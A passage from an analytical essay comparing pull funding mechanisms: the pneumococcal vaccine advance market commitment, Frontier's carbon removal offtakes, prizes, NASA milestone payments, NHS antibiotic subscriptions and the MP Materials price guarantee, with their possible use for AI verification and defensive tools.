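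Kremer and colleagues argue that the vaccine is so cost-effective, at about $83 per year of healthy life at the programme's initial prices, that the AMC was worthwhile if there was "even a small chance" that it sped up adoption. Their figures allow a rough check. If the AMC caused the whole gap with rotavirus, it cost about $150 per healthy year, counting the $1.24 billion in top-ups paid to Pfizer and GSK and $700 million for the 200 million extra doses at $3.50 each. If it caused only a tenth of the gap, the cost was about $1,000, still below the WHO benchmark of $1,638. The cost would exceed the benchmark only if the AMC caused less than about 6% of the gap.

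The AMC looks much worse for a donor who could buy a healthy year elsewhere for $150, the toughest benchmark that Kremer and colleagues use. It roughly matches that alternative if it caused the entire gap, and does worse otherwise. This check may be too harsh, since it treats every top-up dollar as an extra cost, and the firms might have demanded more than $3.50 without the AMC. It still suggests that "a small chance" is enough only for donors without better uses for the money.

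### The critics

The most common complaint about the AMC is that the vaccine was nearly ready when it began. The Pharma Letter's *Gavi pneumonia vaccine pledge wins qualified support from MSF* (2020) describes both Pfizer's and GSK's products as about to enter the market at that time. The critics are right about research. The evaluators found no evidence that the AMC sped up the development of new vaccines, and the manufacturers they interviewed did not claim that it had. The 73 eligible countries make up only about 10% of the world market by value, so it would be surprising if $1.5 billion had changed the research plans of the largest drug companies.

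Defenders of the AMC reply that it was meant to pay for capacity, but the evidence on capacity is also mixed. Pfizer and GSK together spent about $500 million on expanding production, less than half the $1.24 billion they received in top-ups. The evaluators found that the firms had planned at least part of this expansion before the AMC began. However, shortages of the rotavirus vaccine were worse, which Kremer and colleagues take as a sign that firms expanded production of the pneumococcal vaccine faster.

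The AMC did lead to one useful product development, vials that hold four doses instead of one or two. Both firms had to reformulate their vaccines, run new clinical studies and go back to WHO for approval. The larger vials made better use of the limited refrigerated storage in poor countries, increased supply and lowered the cost per dose. The evaluators rate the larger vials among the programme's clearest successes.

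Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the money and were the only two suppliers until December 2019. MSF Access Campaign (2020), the arm of Médecins Sans Frontières that works on access to medicines, argues that a fund meant to encourage competition "essentially served as a subsidy" for the two companies.

UNICEF had tried to avoid this by holding back quantities, partly to give other manufacturers a reason to enter. It still had 52% of the fund left after the second round of contracts and 27% after the third. Serum did enter, but five years later than planned, and it had also received substantial push funding, so it is hard to say how much the reserved money mattered. Kremer and colleagues point out that offering the whole fund sooner might have reached more children. Holding money back does not explain the first shortages, however, because UNICEF contracted every dose that firms offered for 2012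 and 2013.

MSF also objects to the price. Gavi negotiated without knowing the firms' costs, and the critics believe $3.50 was well above them. Kremer and colleagues answer that the relevant figure is the lowest price at which a firm would take part. This can be much higher than the manufacturing cost, because the firm also has to pay for its factory and may fear that richer countries will demand the same discount. Around 2019, lower-income countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more a dose, and the US government was paying $137. Even so, Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one firm would probably have accepted less, since one likely had much higher costs than the other and both kept supplying as prices fell.

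The remaining price matters because Gavi stops paying for countries once they become rich enough. The vaccine accounted for about 31% of Gavi's programme spending in 2016–2020, and the evaluators question whether governments can keep up their contributions. Serum's price may help, but Gavi noted in 2019 that new manufacturers would probably offer their lowest prices only at high volumes, which they would reach only after countries switched to them.

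A copayment of 20 cents may have caused the largest loss. India, which has far more children than any other eligible country, did not start using the pneumococcal vaccine until 2017, and then only in five states. If it had adopted this vaccine as it adopted the Hib vaccine, the programme would have reached 53% more children by 2018. Kremer and colleagues calculate that abolishing the copayment everywhere would have been worth the cost, even against the $150 benchmark, if it had a 9% chance of bringing India in. Chen et al. (2024), in a study funded by Gavi and the Gates Foundation, find that countries that introduced the vaccine late or had low coverage suffered many deaths it could have prevented.

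### The features behind the result

The donors could say in advance what vaccine they wanted. Which strains a vaccine covers can be checked, and the link between those strains and the disease was already well studied, so a vaccine that met the profile was almost certainly useful. WHO could test it with existing staff and procedures, so firms did not have to wait for a new test to be developed, and Gavi's committee could rule within weeks, or overnight.

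Demand was also unusually easy to estimate, because every infant needs three doses and birth rates change slowly. At three doses each, 200 million doses a year is enough for about 67 million children. Yet Gavi and UNICEF forecast too much demand, too early, throughout the programme, and annual purchases never reached 200 million doses. Manufacturers paid to store unsold stock and stopped trusting the forecasts, which is a serious failure in a scheme that depends on their confidence. Forecasts would be far less reliable for a product whose sales depend on a treaty or on how many data centres agree to an inspection.

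The AMC could rely on existing systems to deliver the vaccine. To receive it, a country had to be reaching 70% of its children with the older vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. In most places, clinics then gave both vaccines at the same visits. Of the 57 countries that had introduced the pneumococcal vaccine by 2016, 52 brought its coverage to at least 90% of the older vaccine's level within two years.

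Most importantly, the programme had a buyer with its own money. By the end of 2019 Gavi had sent UNICEF $4.2 billion for 905 million doses, with 29% coming from the AMC and the rest from Gavi's ordinary budget. For a product without such a buyer, a fund offering the same top-up would have had to cover the other 71% as well.

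## Frontier's advance purchases of carbon removal

Carbon removal means taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it for a very long time. The benefit is spread so thinly across the world that nobody gains much by paying for it alone, and there is no equivalent of Gavi to buy it. DT Next's *Nascent market* quotes Hannah Bebbington of Frontier as saying that carbon removal "doesn't necessarily have a natural buyer". Frontier, a subsidiary of the payments company Stripe, tries to create a buyer by choosing suppliers and arranging purchases for a group of companies.

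Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and the consultancy McKinsey launched Frontier in April 2022. Alphabet's press release gave their planned spending as $925 million by 2030, which Frontier now rounds to $1 billion. New funding brought the total to $1.8 billion in June 2026, according to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth*. The buyers it names for the new funding include Google, Shopify, Salesforce, H&M Group and the AI company Anthropic, but not Meta or McKinsey.

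According to Frontier's *Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta, and McKinsey launch advance market commitment*, carbon removal technologies had permanently removed fewer than 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2021, while scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C need about six billion tonnes of removal a year by 2050.

### Two kinds of contract

Young firms can get a prepurchase, which Frontier describes as a payment of roughly $250,000 to $1.5 million before the firm has removed anything. This is close to push funding, because the buyers pay even if the method fails. More mature firms can sign an offtake agreement, usually worth $10 million to $50 million, which pays them for each tonne they deliver.

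A supplier that won't be paid for years can show its contract to lenders and investors to raise the money for a plant. Latitude Media's *Frontier just backed a startup pitching CDR plus energy to data centers* describes a $41 million offtake agreement that will help Arbor, a Californian firm, fund its first commercial plant, in Louisiana. If the plant never works, the buyers owe nothing and the firm's backers take the loss.

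Vaulted Deep, which injects organic waste deep underground, went through both stages. In September 2023, Frontier's buyers prepaid the company for 1,666 tonnes of carbon removal, all of which it delivered. Bioenergy News' *Frontier facilitates $58.3m biomass carbon removal and storage deal with Vaulted Deep* reports that the buyers then agreed to buy 152,480 tonnes by 2027, with options on further tonnes at lower prices. The prepurchase let Frontier test the company as well as the method at low cost.

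Frontier calls its program an advance market commitment, but a start-up has no claim on Frontier's money until it signs a contract. By contrast, any maker of a qualifying vaccine could bid for the pneumococcal subsidy. An offtake agreement addresses the hold-up problem for the factory, but start-ups doing the earlier research have to trust that Frontier will still be buying.

So far Frontier has given firms reason for that trust. It signed $166 million of offtakes in 2023 and $279 million in 2024, according to its *annual update 2024*, and its *annual update 2025* (2026) reports another $254 million. By October 2026 its buyers had contracted a total of $679 million, nearly three-quarters of the original pledge.

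### Choosing suppliers by judgement

At launch, Frontier wanted methods that store carbon for more than 1,000 years, don't compete for arable land, and have a path to costing less than $100 a tonne and removing more than half a billion tonnes a year. It also asked suppliers to involve local communities. Nobody can test the cost and scale conditions when a contract is signed, because they concern what a technology might achieve decades later.

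Frontier therefore relies on experts. A panel of 19 scientists and industry specialists reviewed its first purchases (Frontier 2022). Frontier has since examined more than 500 companies and bought from more than 50.

This is a reasonable way to handle useless products, because the reviewers can turn them down. Frontier can also act on gaps it notices, whereas a funder with a fixed specification would have to wait for firms to apply. Among those 500 companies, Frontier found only a handful working on surficial mineralisation, which means grinding up alkaline rock and leaving it in piles to absorb carbon dioxide. It thought the method could become very large and very cheap, so in 2025 it made a prepurchase in that field and looked for ways to speed it up.

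The disadvantage is that Frontier has to guess which firms will succeed, which OscarD hoped pull funding would make unnecessary. A firm that Frontier rejects gets nothing from it, even if the firm's technology later works, unless Frontier reverses its decision.

Criteria that depend on judgement can also stretch. In June 2026 Frontier published estimates of what each method might cost at very large scale:

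| Method | Possible cost per tonne | Possible scale per year |
|---|---|---|
| Surficial mineralisation | $80–120 | over 10 billion tonnes |
| Ocean alkalinity enhancement (adding alkaline minerals to seawater) | $70–200 | over 10 billion tonnes |
| Storing carbon from plants and organic waste | $60–200 | 1–5 billion tonnes |
| Enhanced rock weathering (spreading crushed rock on fields) | $75–200 | 1–2 billion tonnes |
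| Direct air capture (machines that filter air) | $200–300 | over 10 billion tonnes |

Direct air capture costs well over Frontier's original limit of $100, yet Frontier signed an offtake for it with Phlair in 2025. Frontier now thinks the method needs large energy savings, or buyers who strongly prefer it, to become a meaningful part of the mix. Frontier may have been right to keep the option open, but a company deciding whether to fund its own research would learn little from the $100 limit about what Frontier will buy.

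### Measuring a tonne

The buyer never sees the product. The supplier collects data according to a written protocol and sends them to a registry, which checks them and issues a credit for each tonne. When the buyer uses the tonne in a climate claim, it "retires" the credit so that nobody else can use it. When Frontier began, no independent registry or protocol existed for permanent removal. The field had to build its testing system while selling the product, whereas the pneumococcal programme could use WHO's existing one.

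Some carbon removal methods produce more trustworthy credits than others. The fuel company Gevo captures carbon dioxide from fermentation at an ethanol plant in North Dakota and stores it more than a mile beneath the site. An operator can calculate the net removal by metering the gas injected into the well and subtracting the emissions from running the equipment.

In rock weathering, crushed rock reacts with carbon dioxide across whole farms, and suppliers take soil samples to estimate how much has reacted. Removing a billion tonnes a year this way would take about a billion acres, so Frontier wants suppliers to move from sampling towards models. Minerals added to the ocean disperse, and the water absorbs carbon dioxide over a wide area, so suppliers need a model from the start. Frontier says the ocean method still needs trustworthy models, among other things, but it has signed a $31.3 million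 offtake agreement with Planetary. According to Frontier (2025), Planetary's pilot project had delivered the first verified tonnes of this kind.

Independent researchers are more cautious. *Voluntary demand for Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Johnstone, Probst and colleagues, 2026) finds that many methods still have little evidence of real-world performance and that serious measurement problems remain.

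Buyers have only a weak incentive to check a supplier's measurements. A company that buys a tonne of carbon removal to support a climate claim gets the same credit whether or not the supplier measured correctly, and its main risk is embarrassment if someone finds an error. Carbon removal has no real equivalent of the copayment that makes a health ministry refuse a bad vaccine, so accurate measurement depends heavily on the registry.

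Measurement also affects which methods buyers fund. *Durable CDR Market Update* (Rink, 2026) reports that methods based on plants and organic waste made up 96% of the tonnes that all buyers contracted in 2025. Rink works for CDR.fyi, which tracks the market and sells data to it. He attributes the high share partly to relatively clear measurement and lower capital costs, and says that doubts about measurement and regulation have held back rock weathering and ocean methods. On Frontier's estimates, the ocean method could eventually remove at least twice as much as the methods buyers now prefer.

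### Deliveries, prices and failures

Frontier's *Progress* (2026), a dashboard updated in October, shows 1,835,427 tonnes contracted and 91,837 delivered, or 5%. More than two-thirds of the deliveries came after November 2025. At the average contract price, the delivered tonnes are worth about $34 million, so most of the $679 million in contracts is for carbon removal that has not yet been delivered.

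Some of the delay is unavoidable when paying for plants that don't exist yet. Stockholm Exergi, a Swedish heating company, signed a $48.6 million offtake agreement in June 2024 to capture carbon dioxide from a plant that burns biomass. Frontier (2024) expected removal to start in 2028. In 2025, Frontier's suppliers began building capacity for another 1.4 million tonnes a year, more than double the amount they started in 2024.

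In its letter to buyers for 2025, Frontier acknowledged that many companies had also failed to meet their contracts, delivering late or delivering less than agreed. Registries took longer than expected to verify tonnes, equipment performed worse as firms scaled it up, and some firms had to wait for underground storage to open. According to the dashboard, some deliveries "may not materialize at all".

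Prices remain far above $100. The table includes an agreement Frontier announced in December 2025 with NULIFE, a Canadian firm that turns waste into oil and stores it in salt caverns. It also includes one with 44.01, a company founded in Oman that turns carbon dioxide into rock underground (Gulam, 2026, *Oman's 44.01 secures $11.7mn carbon-removal offtake deals*).

| Supplier | Contract | Tonnes | Price per tonne | Delivery |
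|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaulted Deep | $58.3 million | 152,480 | $382 | 2024–2027 |
| Arbor | $41 million | 116,000 | $353 | from 2028 |
| NULIFE | $44.2 million | 122,000 | $362 | 2026–2030 |
| 44.01 | $11.7 million | 20,932 | $559 | 2028–2031 |

Contracts since November 2025 average about $415 a tonne, up from $363 for earlier ones. The increase is weak evidence of whether any particular method is getting cheaper, because Frontier keeps adding new methods. Vaulted Deep's lower-priced options are better evidence of falling costs, although they are only a forecast until someone exercises them. Rink expects prices to settle at different levels for different methods, and doubts that the market as a whole is heading for $100 a tonne.

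Running Tide, an ocean carbon removal company, shut down in 2024, and American University's *Observations from CDR in 2025* (2026) raises the concern that this put investors off marine projects more generally. Two of the best-known direct air capture firms are looking for other income, according to American University's *Rupture, Trough, and Recovery of CDR* (2026). Climeworks now sells portfolios that include nature-based removal, and Heirloom is working with United Airlines on aviation fuel.

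An offtake does little for a firm that runs out of cash before it delivers. Rink found that equity investment fell in 2025, and that more than 70% of suppliers looking for finance wanted it within three to six months. About 70% named grants and subsidies as a priority. OscarD conceded that pull funding has this weakness, and Frontier's prepurchases are too small to solve the problem for a company that has to build a plant.

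### Microsoft's retreat

Frontier is the second-largest buyer of permanent carbon removal, after Microsoft. S&P Global, citing CDR.fyi, puts Microsoft's purchases at more than 36.4 million tonnes and Frontier's at about 1.8 million. Microsoft accounted for 78.5% of all publicly contracted tonnes as of April 2026.

Frontier helped firms get started, while Microsoft bought removal at scale to meet its own goal of becoming carbon negative by 2030. CDR.fyi (2024) observed that Microsoft preferred large contracts for partly developed technologies, whereas Frontier made small early purchases from firms with new ideas. At that time, 84% of Microsoft's volume came from two suppliers of bioenergy with carbon capture, which burns biomass for energy and stores the carbon dioxide.

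In April 2026, Microsoft staff told several developers that the company was suspending purchases, in at least one case for financial reasons. Exame's *Microsoft teria encerrado maior programa de créditos de carbono no mundo* (2026), relaying Bloomberg's report, adds that a spokesperson denied that all buying had stopped for good. *Un accord symbolique pour Microsoft dans la course au climat* (Servan, 2026) reports that Microsoft signed another contract in June, for nearly 37,000 tonnes from the Indian firm Alt Carbon.

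NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Cuts Purchases Of Carbon Removals By 80% Amid AI Push* (2026) still reports a very large fall, using estimates from the research firm BloombergNEF, which appears to count a wider range of credits than CDR.fyi. Microsoft bought 8.55 million tonnes in the year to mid-July, about 80% less than in the same period of 2025, and the whole market shrank by 66% to 18 million tonnes. These figures imply that all other buyers together bought roughly ten million tonnes in each period, so they neither cut their purchases as Microsoft did nor made up for its cuts. Microsoft's emissions had risen by 25% the year before, largely because of AI, so its own target required more removal while it was buying less.

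The gap was widest in the expensive methods. Sylvera's *Carbon Market Data Snapshot Q2 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft's purchases from bioenergy with carbon capture fell from 13.3 million tonnes to 1.28 million, while other buyers' purchases fell from 0.84 million to 0.79 million. Purchases of direct air capture fell by 93%. Other buyers bought nearly three times as much removal from planting trees and restoring vegetation, but this kind of removal is cheaper and less permanent.

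Microsoft does not seem to have broken any contracts. Four developers that had agreements with it told Bloomberg that they had heard nothing about a pause, and an executive at the energy company Yinson told S&P Global's news service that he saw no widespread renegotiation. Suppliers lost future demand that they had expected but nobody had promised. A buyers' group of AI companies would protect its suppliers only for the purchases its members had signed contracts to make.

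Rink is more optimistic, because purchases by companies other than Microsoft and Frontier grew by an average of 151% a year from 2021 to 2025. These companies account for only 17% of contracted tonnes but 90% of those delivered. However, 80% of the tonnes delivered in 2025 came from biochar, a charcoal-like material that suppliers can also sell as a physical product. Most delivered removal therefore comes from a method that was already close to market, which is weak evidence of whether advance commitments can bring about methods that are far from it.

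### Demand after the contracts end

Frontier claims some credit for the field's growth from a dozen or so companies in 2022 to hundreds. It may deserve some, but Microsoft and several governments were supporting the same firms, and nobody has found a comparison like the one between the pneumococcal and rotavirus vaccines. Frontier's strongest evidence is narrower. It signed offtake agreements with seven companies in 2025, and five of them had not previously signed one with any customer.

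Frontier worries most about demand. It estimates that removal at the scale of billions of tonnes would need hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2050, far more than companies will spend voluntarily. It is therefore using the new money differently, for about 10 to 15 large bets, with contracts of eight to ten years, some running to 2040. Each supplier must explain credibly how public policy will pay for its tonnes by the time the contract expires, for example through a carbon market that accepts removal credits, a regulation that requires the practice, or direct government purchases.

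Policy has started to produce some demand. The Brussels Times' *€120m pledged for carbon removal in EU-backed private sector push* describes a buyers' club, backed by the European Commission, whose 24 companies have signed or planned agreements for more than 390,000 tonnes at around €300 a tonne. But the club is also voluntary, and its total is less than a twentieth of what Microsoft bought in the first half of a bad year. Rink does not expect policy to replace Microsoft's demand in the next few years. Johnstone and colleagues doubt that the international schemes for airlines and for trading between countries will help much, because their credits sell for far less than most removal costs.

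Under its new rule, Frontier is likely to favour places that have already passed such policies or are close to doing so. If governments don't follow through, suppliers will have working plants but no customers when their contracts run out.

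## Prizes, milestone payments, subscriptions and price guarantees

The pneumococcal programme paid per dose, and Frontier pays per tonne. Per-unit payment works badly for products that aren't sold in units. Anyone can copy a published method for checking what a chip is doing for free, and a laboratory that can identify a new pathogen overnight is worth paying for even in a year when none appears. Some firms also run out of money long before they can deliver anything. Funders can pay for results in other ways, each of which leaves different risks with the firm.

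### Prizes

Prizes work well for knowledge that others can copy. Suppose a method for testing secure hardware costs $2 million to develop and 100 companies could use it. Half of them value it at $50,000 and half at $10,000, so it is worth $3 million in total. If the developer patents the method, the most profitable price is $50,000, which brings in $2.5 million but shuts out the 50 companies that value it less. A funder could instead offer a $2.5 million prize if the winner publishes the method. The developer would earn the same amount, and all 100 companies could use the method.

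The funder of a prize has to guess the right amount, whereas a patent holder's income depends on how useful customers find the invention. The contestants also carry nearly all the research risk. If five equally good teams compete for a $2.5 million prize, each can expect to win $500,000 on average, so none can justify spending $2 million. The funder can raise the prize or limit the number of entrants, but limiting entrants means choosing teams in advance again.

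Some contestants have motives besides the money. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a reusable crewed craft to the edge of space twice within two weeks. SpaceShipOne won it in 2004, after the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had spent more than $20 million on the project. The prize brought in more private money than it paid out, but it bought only a demonstration. SpaceShipOne never flew again, and Virgin Galactic, which licensed the technology, did not begin commercial flights until 2023. Ho and Taylor prefer AMCs to prizes partly because a government that keeps buying gives the technology real users, whose experience helps to improve it.

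A one-off payment is a particular problem for anything that needs upkeep, because the winner only has to pass on the day of the test. A year later, the winning tool may not run on the newest chips, or someone may have found a way to fool it, and nobody has a contract to fix it. This matters more for tools that find and repair software flaws, like those in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, than for the verification contest that IFP proposes, which would mainly produce knowledge of how people cheat. The funder could hold back part of the prize until the tool passes a new test a year later, but a small company would then wait even longer for its money.

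### Milestone payments

Milestone payments shorten a firm's wait for money. The funder and a chosen firm agree on a list of steps, such as a design review or an engine test, and attach a fixed sum to each. If a step costs more than expected, the firm pays the difference. The funder risks paying for the early steps of a project that the firm never finishes.

NASA used milestone payments to replace the Space Shuttle's cargo flights to the International Space Station. According to NASA's history of the programme, the agency set aside a fixed $500 million in 2005 to help private companies develop cargo spacecraft. By the end of the 2008 fiscal year it had spent about $290 million, 95% of it on milestone payments. One of its first two partners, Rocketplane Kistler, failed to raise the private finance it had promised, so NASA ended the agreement in 2007 and replaced the company with another. NASA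 would have found it harder to end a conventional development contract.

NASA exceeded the fixed budget. According to a briefing for a hearing of the House Science Committee (2011), it had spent $1.25 billion on commercial cargo without a single demonstration flight to the station. This included the original $500 million budget and another $288 million in development money, which NASA had requested to reduce risk and improve the schedule. The remaining $466 million went to the companies under the contracts for the cargo flights, years before the first delivery. The Shuttle was about to make its last flight and NASA had only two suppliers to replace it, so it could not easily let them fail. This was the hold-up problem in reverse, because the buyer had few alternatives.

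SpaceX reached the station in May 2012, and the programme is usually counted as a success. The purchase contracts probably explain much of that success. NASA signed them in 2008, while the spacecraft were still in development, so the companies and their investors knew they had a customer. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Commercial Resupply Services to the International Space Station*, the first round covered 31 missions for $5.9 billion, or $191.3 million each. The development money was only about 13% of that total. In 2016 NASA awarded a second round, worth up to $14 billion, to three companies. It added the third for redundancy, according to the Inspector General.

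The same approach did less well for crewed flights. NASA awarded fixed-price contracts to Boeing and SpaceX in 2014, and the program later ran into the problems named in the title of an audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General, *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. A fixed price protects the funder only as long as the funder is willing to let the supplier lose money or quit.

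Milestone payments also require a funder that understands the engineering. NASA knew what a spacecraft must do to approach the station safely and could review each design. Before paying for an AI verification device this way, a government would need staff who can tell whether a prototype that passes its early milestones is likely to lead to a working product.

### Advance purchases at risk

If a product is urgent, the funder may want the factory built before anyone knows whether the product works. Suppose a vaccine has a 40% chance of success, its factory costs $500 million, and building the factory before the trial results are in would make a successful vaccine available six months earlier. A firm that builds early has a 60% chance of wasting the factory, which is an expected loss of $300 million. Building early is worthwhile if six months of vaccination is worth more than $750 million,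 since 40% of $750 million is $300 million. In a pandemic it is worth far more than that, but the firm would collect only a small part of the benefit, so the government has a reason to take the risk.

In 2020 the United States government agreed to pay Pfizer for vaccine doses only after regulators had authorised the vaccine. Ho and Taylor write that the government paid drug companies only if their vaccines had passed clinical trials, and they count this among the reasons for the vaccine programme's popularity, but it was not true of the programme as a whole. Moderna received close to $1 billion towards development, in addition to a contract worth about $1.5 billion for its first 100 million doses. The government also promised AstraZeneca up to $1.2 billion for a vaccine that American regulators never authorised.

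Pfizer could afford to develop its vaccine at its own risk, so a promise to buy was enough. Moderna had never brought a product to market and needed cash during development, so its deal combined push and pull funding. Small developers of defensive AI hardware, such as Lucid Computing, are in a position like Moderna's.

Paying early for several candidates makes sense when they differ enough that one failure doesn't imply another, and when a trusted body will eventually give a clear verdict on each. Both conditions held for the US government. Without the verdicts, it could have stockpiled doses with no way to tell which were worth using.

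### Subscriptions

Doctors try to reserve new antibiotics for infections that resist older ones, because each use gives bacteria another chance to adapt. A company paid by the pill therefore earns less when doctors prescribe responsibly. England's National Health Service (NHS) instead pays a fixed annual fee for access, however much of the drug hospitals use. The developer still bears the risk that its research fails or regulators reject the drug, but the NHS may pay for years for a drug it turns out not to need.

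The UK's antibiotic subscription pilot began in July 2022 with two drugs, Pfizer's ceftazidime–avibactam and Shionogi's cefiderocol, and capped the fee for each at £10 million a year. NICE, the body that judges whether medicines are good value for the NHS, explains the figure in *Lessons learnt from the UK project to test new models*. Officials took published estimates of the worldwide reward that would make a new antibiotic worth developing and scaled them down to England's share of the global pharmaceutical market. The calculation assumes that other countries will pay their shares too. If they don't, £10 million a year from England does little to change a company's plans.

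NICE also tried to estimate the drugs' value directly. It included benefits to people who never take them, such as less spread of infection, safer surgery, and having a backup if existing drugs stop working. Valuing each year of healthy life at £20,000, it found that both drugs were worth more than the cap. Some people at NICE's workshops thought this could reassure taxpayers that the NHS was not overpaying, given how uncertain the modelling was, while others thought it could mean that the companies had not received the full value of their products.

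The modelling took a lot of work, and the final estimates still relied on expert opinion. For the permanent scheme, the NHS replaced the modelling with a points system. NHS England's *Antimicrobial Products Subscription Model* (2023) sets out 17 criteria in three groups. Clinical experts each rated the criteria relative to the one they thought most important, then agreed on a common set of weights. Effectiveness and unmet need count for 45% of the score, benefits to the health system for 30%, and pharmacological benefits, such as a new way of attacking bacteria, for 25%.

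Some of the criteria are as easy to check as the strains in a pneumococcal vaccine. A drug gets full marks for activity against priority pathogens if laboratory tests show that it works against all three of the bacteria that WHO ranks as critical. Others depend on the panel's view of the evidence. The total then decides the fee that England pays, as NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model* lays out:

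| Share of the maximum score | Annual fee |
|---|---|
| 80% or more | £20 million |
| 70–79% | £15 million |
| 60–69% | £10 million |
| 50–59% | £5 million |
| Below 50% | No contract |

Because payments rise in steps between bands, a small scoring judgement can change a drug's payment by millions of pounds a year. Resistance to older drugs sometimes also protects bacteria against a new one, and the absence of this "cross-resistance" accounts for 4.5% of the total score. A drug that scores 72 with full marks on that criterion earns £15 million a year, but with no marks on it, the same drug scores 67.5 and earns £10 million. Several respondents to the consultation called the thresholds too simple, and many thought very few products would reach the top band.

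To keep its contract, the company must guarantee supply, report on its performance and stop linking its sales staff's pay to sales of the drug. Hospitals still pay an invoice price for each order, but in the pilot NHS England subtracted those payments from the company's quarterly fee. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Everything you need to know about the NHS antibiotic subscription model*, the price should be neither so high that it discourages appropriate use nor so low that it encourages waste. A buyer of any standby service could do the same, since a small charge per use discourages needless calls without making the supplier's income depend on how often it is called.

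In an outbreak, the company could have to supply far more than its fixed fee covers. Several respondents quoted in NHS England's summary said this would make the contract undeliverable, and others worried that having to hold several months of stock would exclude small firms. Both problems would also affect a firm on retainer to respond to cyber attacks, which would get most of its calls at the same time. Its contract would have to limit the included work and set a price for anything beyond it.

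Subscriptions can also widen access to products whose extra units cost almost nothing to make. In 2016 Australia paid 1.2 billion Australian dollars for five years of unlimited hepatitis C treatment, aiming to treat as many patients as possible. Researchers later estimated that the country was on track to avert about 8,500 deaths by 2030. Extra copies of defensive software also cost almost nothing, so a government could pay one fee and let every hospital or water company install it.

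It is too early to say whether the English model leads to new antibiotics. The pilot could not test this because both drugs already existed when the NHS chose them. Rebecca Glover, a researcher at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, complained in 2023 that the scheme had no published performance indicators or robust evaluation. The Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, judged that the two lower bands were too small to stimulate more research. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m* gives an annual budget of £100m, which at English rates would cover five drugs in the top band or twenty in the bottom one.

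The process has also been slow. NHS England expected to take six to eight months from advertising a round to signing contracts. It invited bids in August 2024 and planned to finalise contracts in March 2026. In June 2026, a health minister said that awards were likely in November and contracts would start in early 2027 (Parallel Parliament, *Antimicrobials*, 2026). AI developers could hardly wait that long, because their market changes within months.

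Other countries may now adopt subscriptions too. The European Union adopted a reform of its pharmaceutical laws on 25 November 2026, and the German Center for Infection Research, in *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted* (2026), calls on Germany to use the reform's voluntary subscription model. If large countries do, England's fee will start to work as officials intended, as one share of a worldwide reward.

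### Price guarantees

A price guarantee covers the gap when the market price falls below an agreed floor. With a floor of $110, the government adds $40 when the market price is $70 and nothing when it is $120. The firm still has to produce the goods at a reasonable cost. A price guarantee suits a product that already has buyers but whose price could fall so far that firms won't risk building a factory.

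In July 2025, the US Department of Defense guaranteed MP Materials, the only American company that mines rare earths, $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium for ten years. China dominates the market for this material, which is used in powerful magnets, and whether a mine elsewhere can survive depends largely on Chinese prices. According to Argus Media's *US DoD to invest $400mn in rare earth producer MP* (2025), the guaranteed price was more than $40 above the Chinese benchmark at the time.

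The guarantee has since become much cheaper for the government. In the third quarter of 2026, MP Materials sold 1,020 tonnes and received $8.1 million under the agreement, or about $8 a kilogram (MP Materials, 2026). If the gap between the market price and the guaranteed price had been $40 a kilogram, the same sales would have cost the government about $41 million. For the fourth quarter, the company forecasts a market price of around $100 a kilogram and another $8 from the guarantee (finanzen.at, *MP Materials posts surprise adjusted profit*, 2026). It still made a net loss of $20.7 million in the third quarter, since the price floor does not limit its costs.

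Besides setting the price floor, the government bought $400 million of preferred stock, which gave it a 15% stake and made it the largest shareholder. Magnetics Magazine's *MP Materials Announces Transformational Public Private Partnership with the Department of Defense* reports that two banks committed $1 billion of finance, and that the department will ensure that defence and commercial customers buy every magnet from a planned new factory for ten years. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University puts the factory's capacity at 10,000 tonnes a year. Kannan, Handler and Lange (2025), in *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership*, think the package could make American magnets competitive worldwide. If it does, it will be hard to tell how much the price floor contributed, because the company also received the equity investment, bank finance and guaranteed buyers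 in the same month.

A price guarantee moves the risk of foreign competition to taxpayers. Ho and Taylor blame cheap Chinese panels for the failure of Solyndra, a solar company that defaulted on a government-backed loan of about $500 million. With a price floor, the government would have paid a little each year instead of losing the loan at once, and it might have kept paying for a factory that could never compete. A rival country can also deliberately push the price down to raise the government's bill. The agreement with MP Materials covers material the company stockpiles as well as what it sells, so the government could pay for output that nobody wants yet.

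A price guarantee needs a market price that the firm cannot control. If the government paid the difference between the guaranteed price and whatever the firm charged, the firm could sell cheaply to a friendly customer, collect a larger payment and share the gain with that customer. Magnet materials have a published benchmark price, but AI verification devices have no market price. For a secure version of an ordinary AI chip, the standard chip's price could serve as the benchmark. The government could pay a fixed premium over it, or reward the maker with easier access to export markets instead of money.

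### Matching the form to the product

None of these forms is enough on its own for software that needs upkeep. A prize can pay for the first version and a subscription for later ones, but the buyer then has to keep checking that the supplier is maintaining the software. Frequent retesting and short contracts make this easier but reduce the value of the promise to the firm. Under its guidance, the NHS offers three-year contracts that can be extended to a total of 15 years, and it can lower the payment band or end the contract. A contract paying £10 million a year would total £150 million over 15 years, but if each of the four three-year renewals has an 80% chance, the expected total is about £101 million. The contract is worth even less to an investor who discounts distant income.

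A better compromise is to make the contract longer and tie each year's payment to a test that the supplier doesn't see beforehand. For a tool that repairs software flaws, the test could use flaws that others found in the previous few months. The supplier then loses money for poor work but not because a new government has different priorities.

The table assumes that the funder can describe what it wants. Small firms may need milestone payments or grants as well in every row.

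| Product | Form that fits | What triggers payment | Main risk left with the firm | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyable knowledge, such as a test method | Prize, on condition that the winner publishes | Passing a test once | The cost of a losing entry | Nobody maintains the result |
| Manufactured units without a market | AMC or offtake agreement | Delivery of units that meet the specification | Failed research or a late factory | The funder misjudges cost or demand |
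| Manufactured units with a market but an unreliable price | Price guarantee | A published price below the floor | High production costs | No independent market price exists |
| Standby services, such as emergency response | Subscription | Proof of readiness in each period | A surge in demand | Readiness is hard to check until an emergency |
| Software that needs upkeep | Prize for the first version, then a long subscription | Passing a new, unseen test each year | Falling behind new threats | The tests become predictable or out of date |

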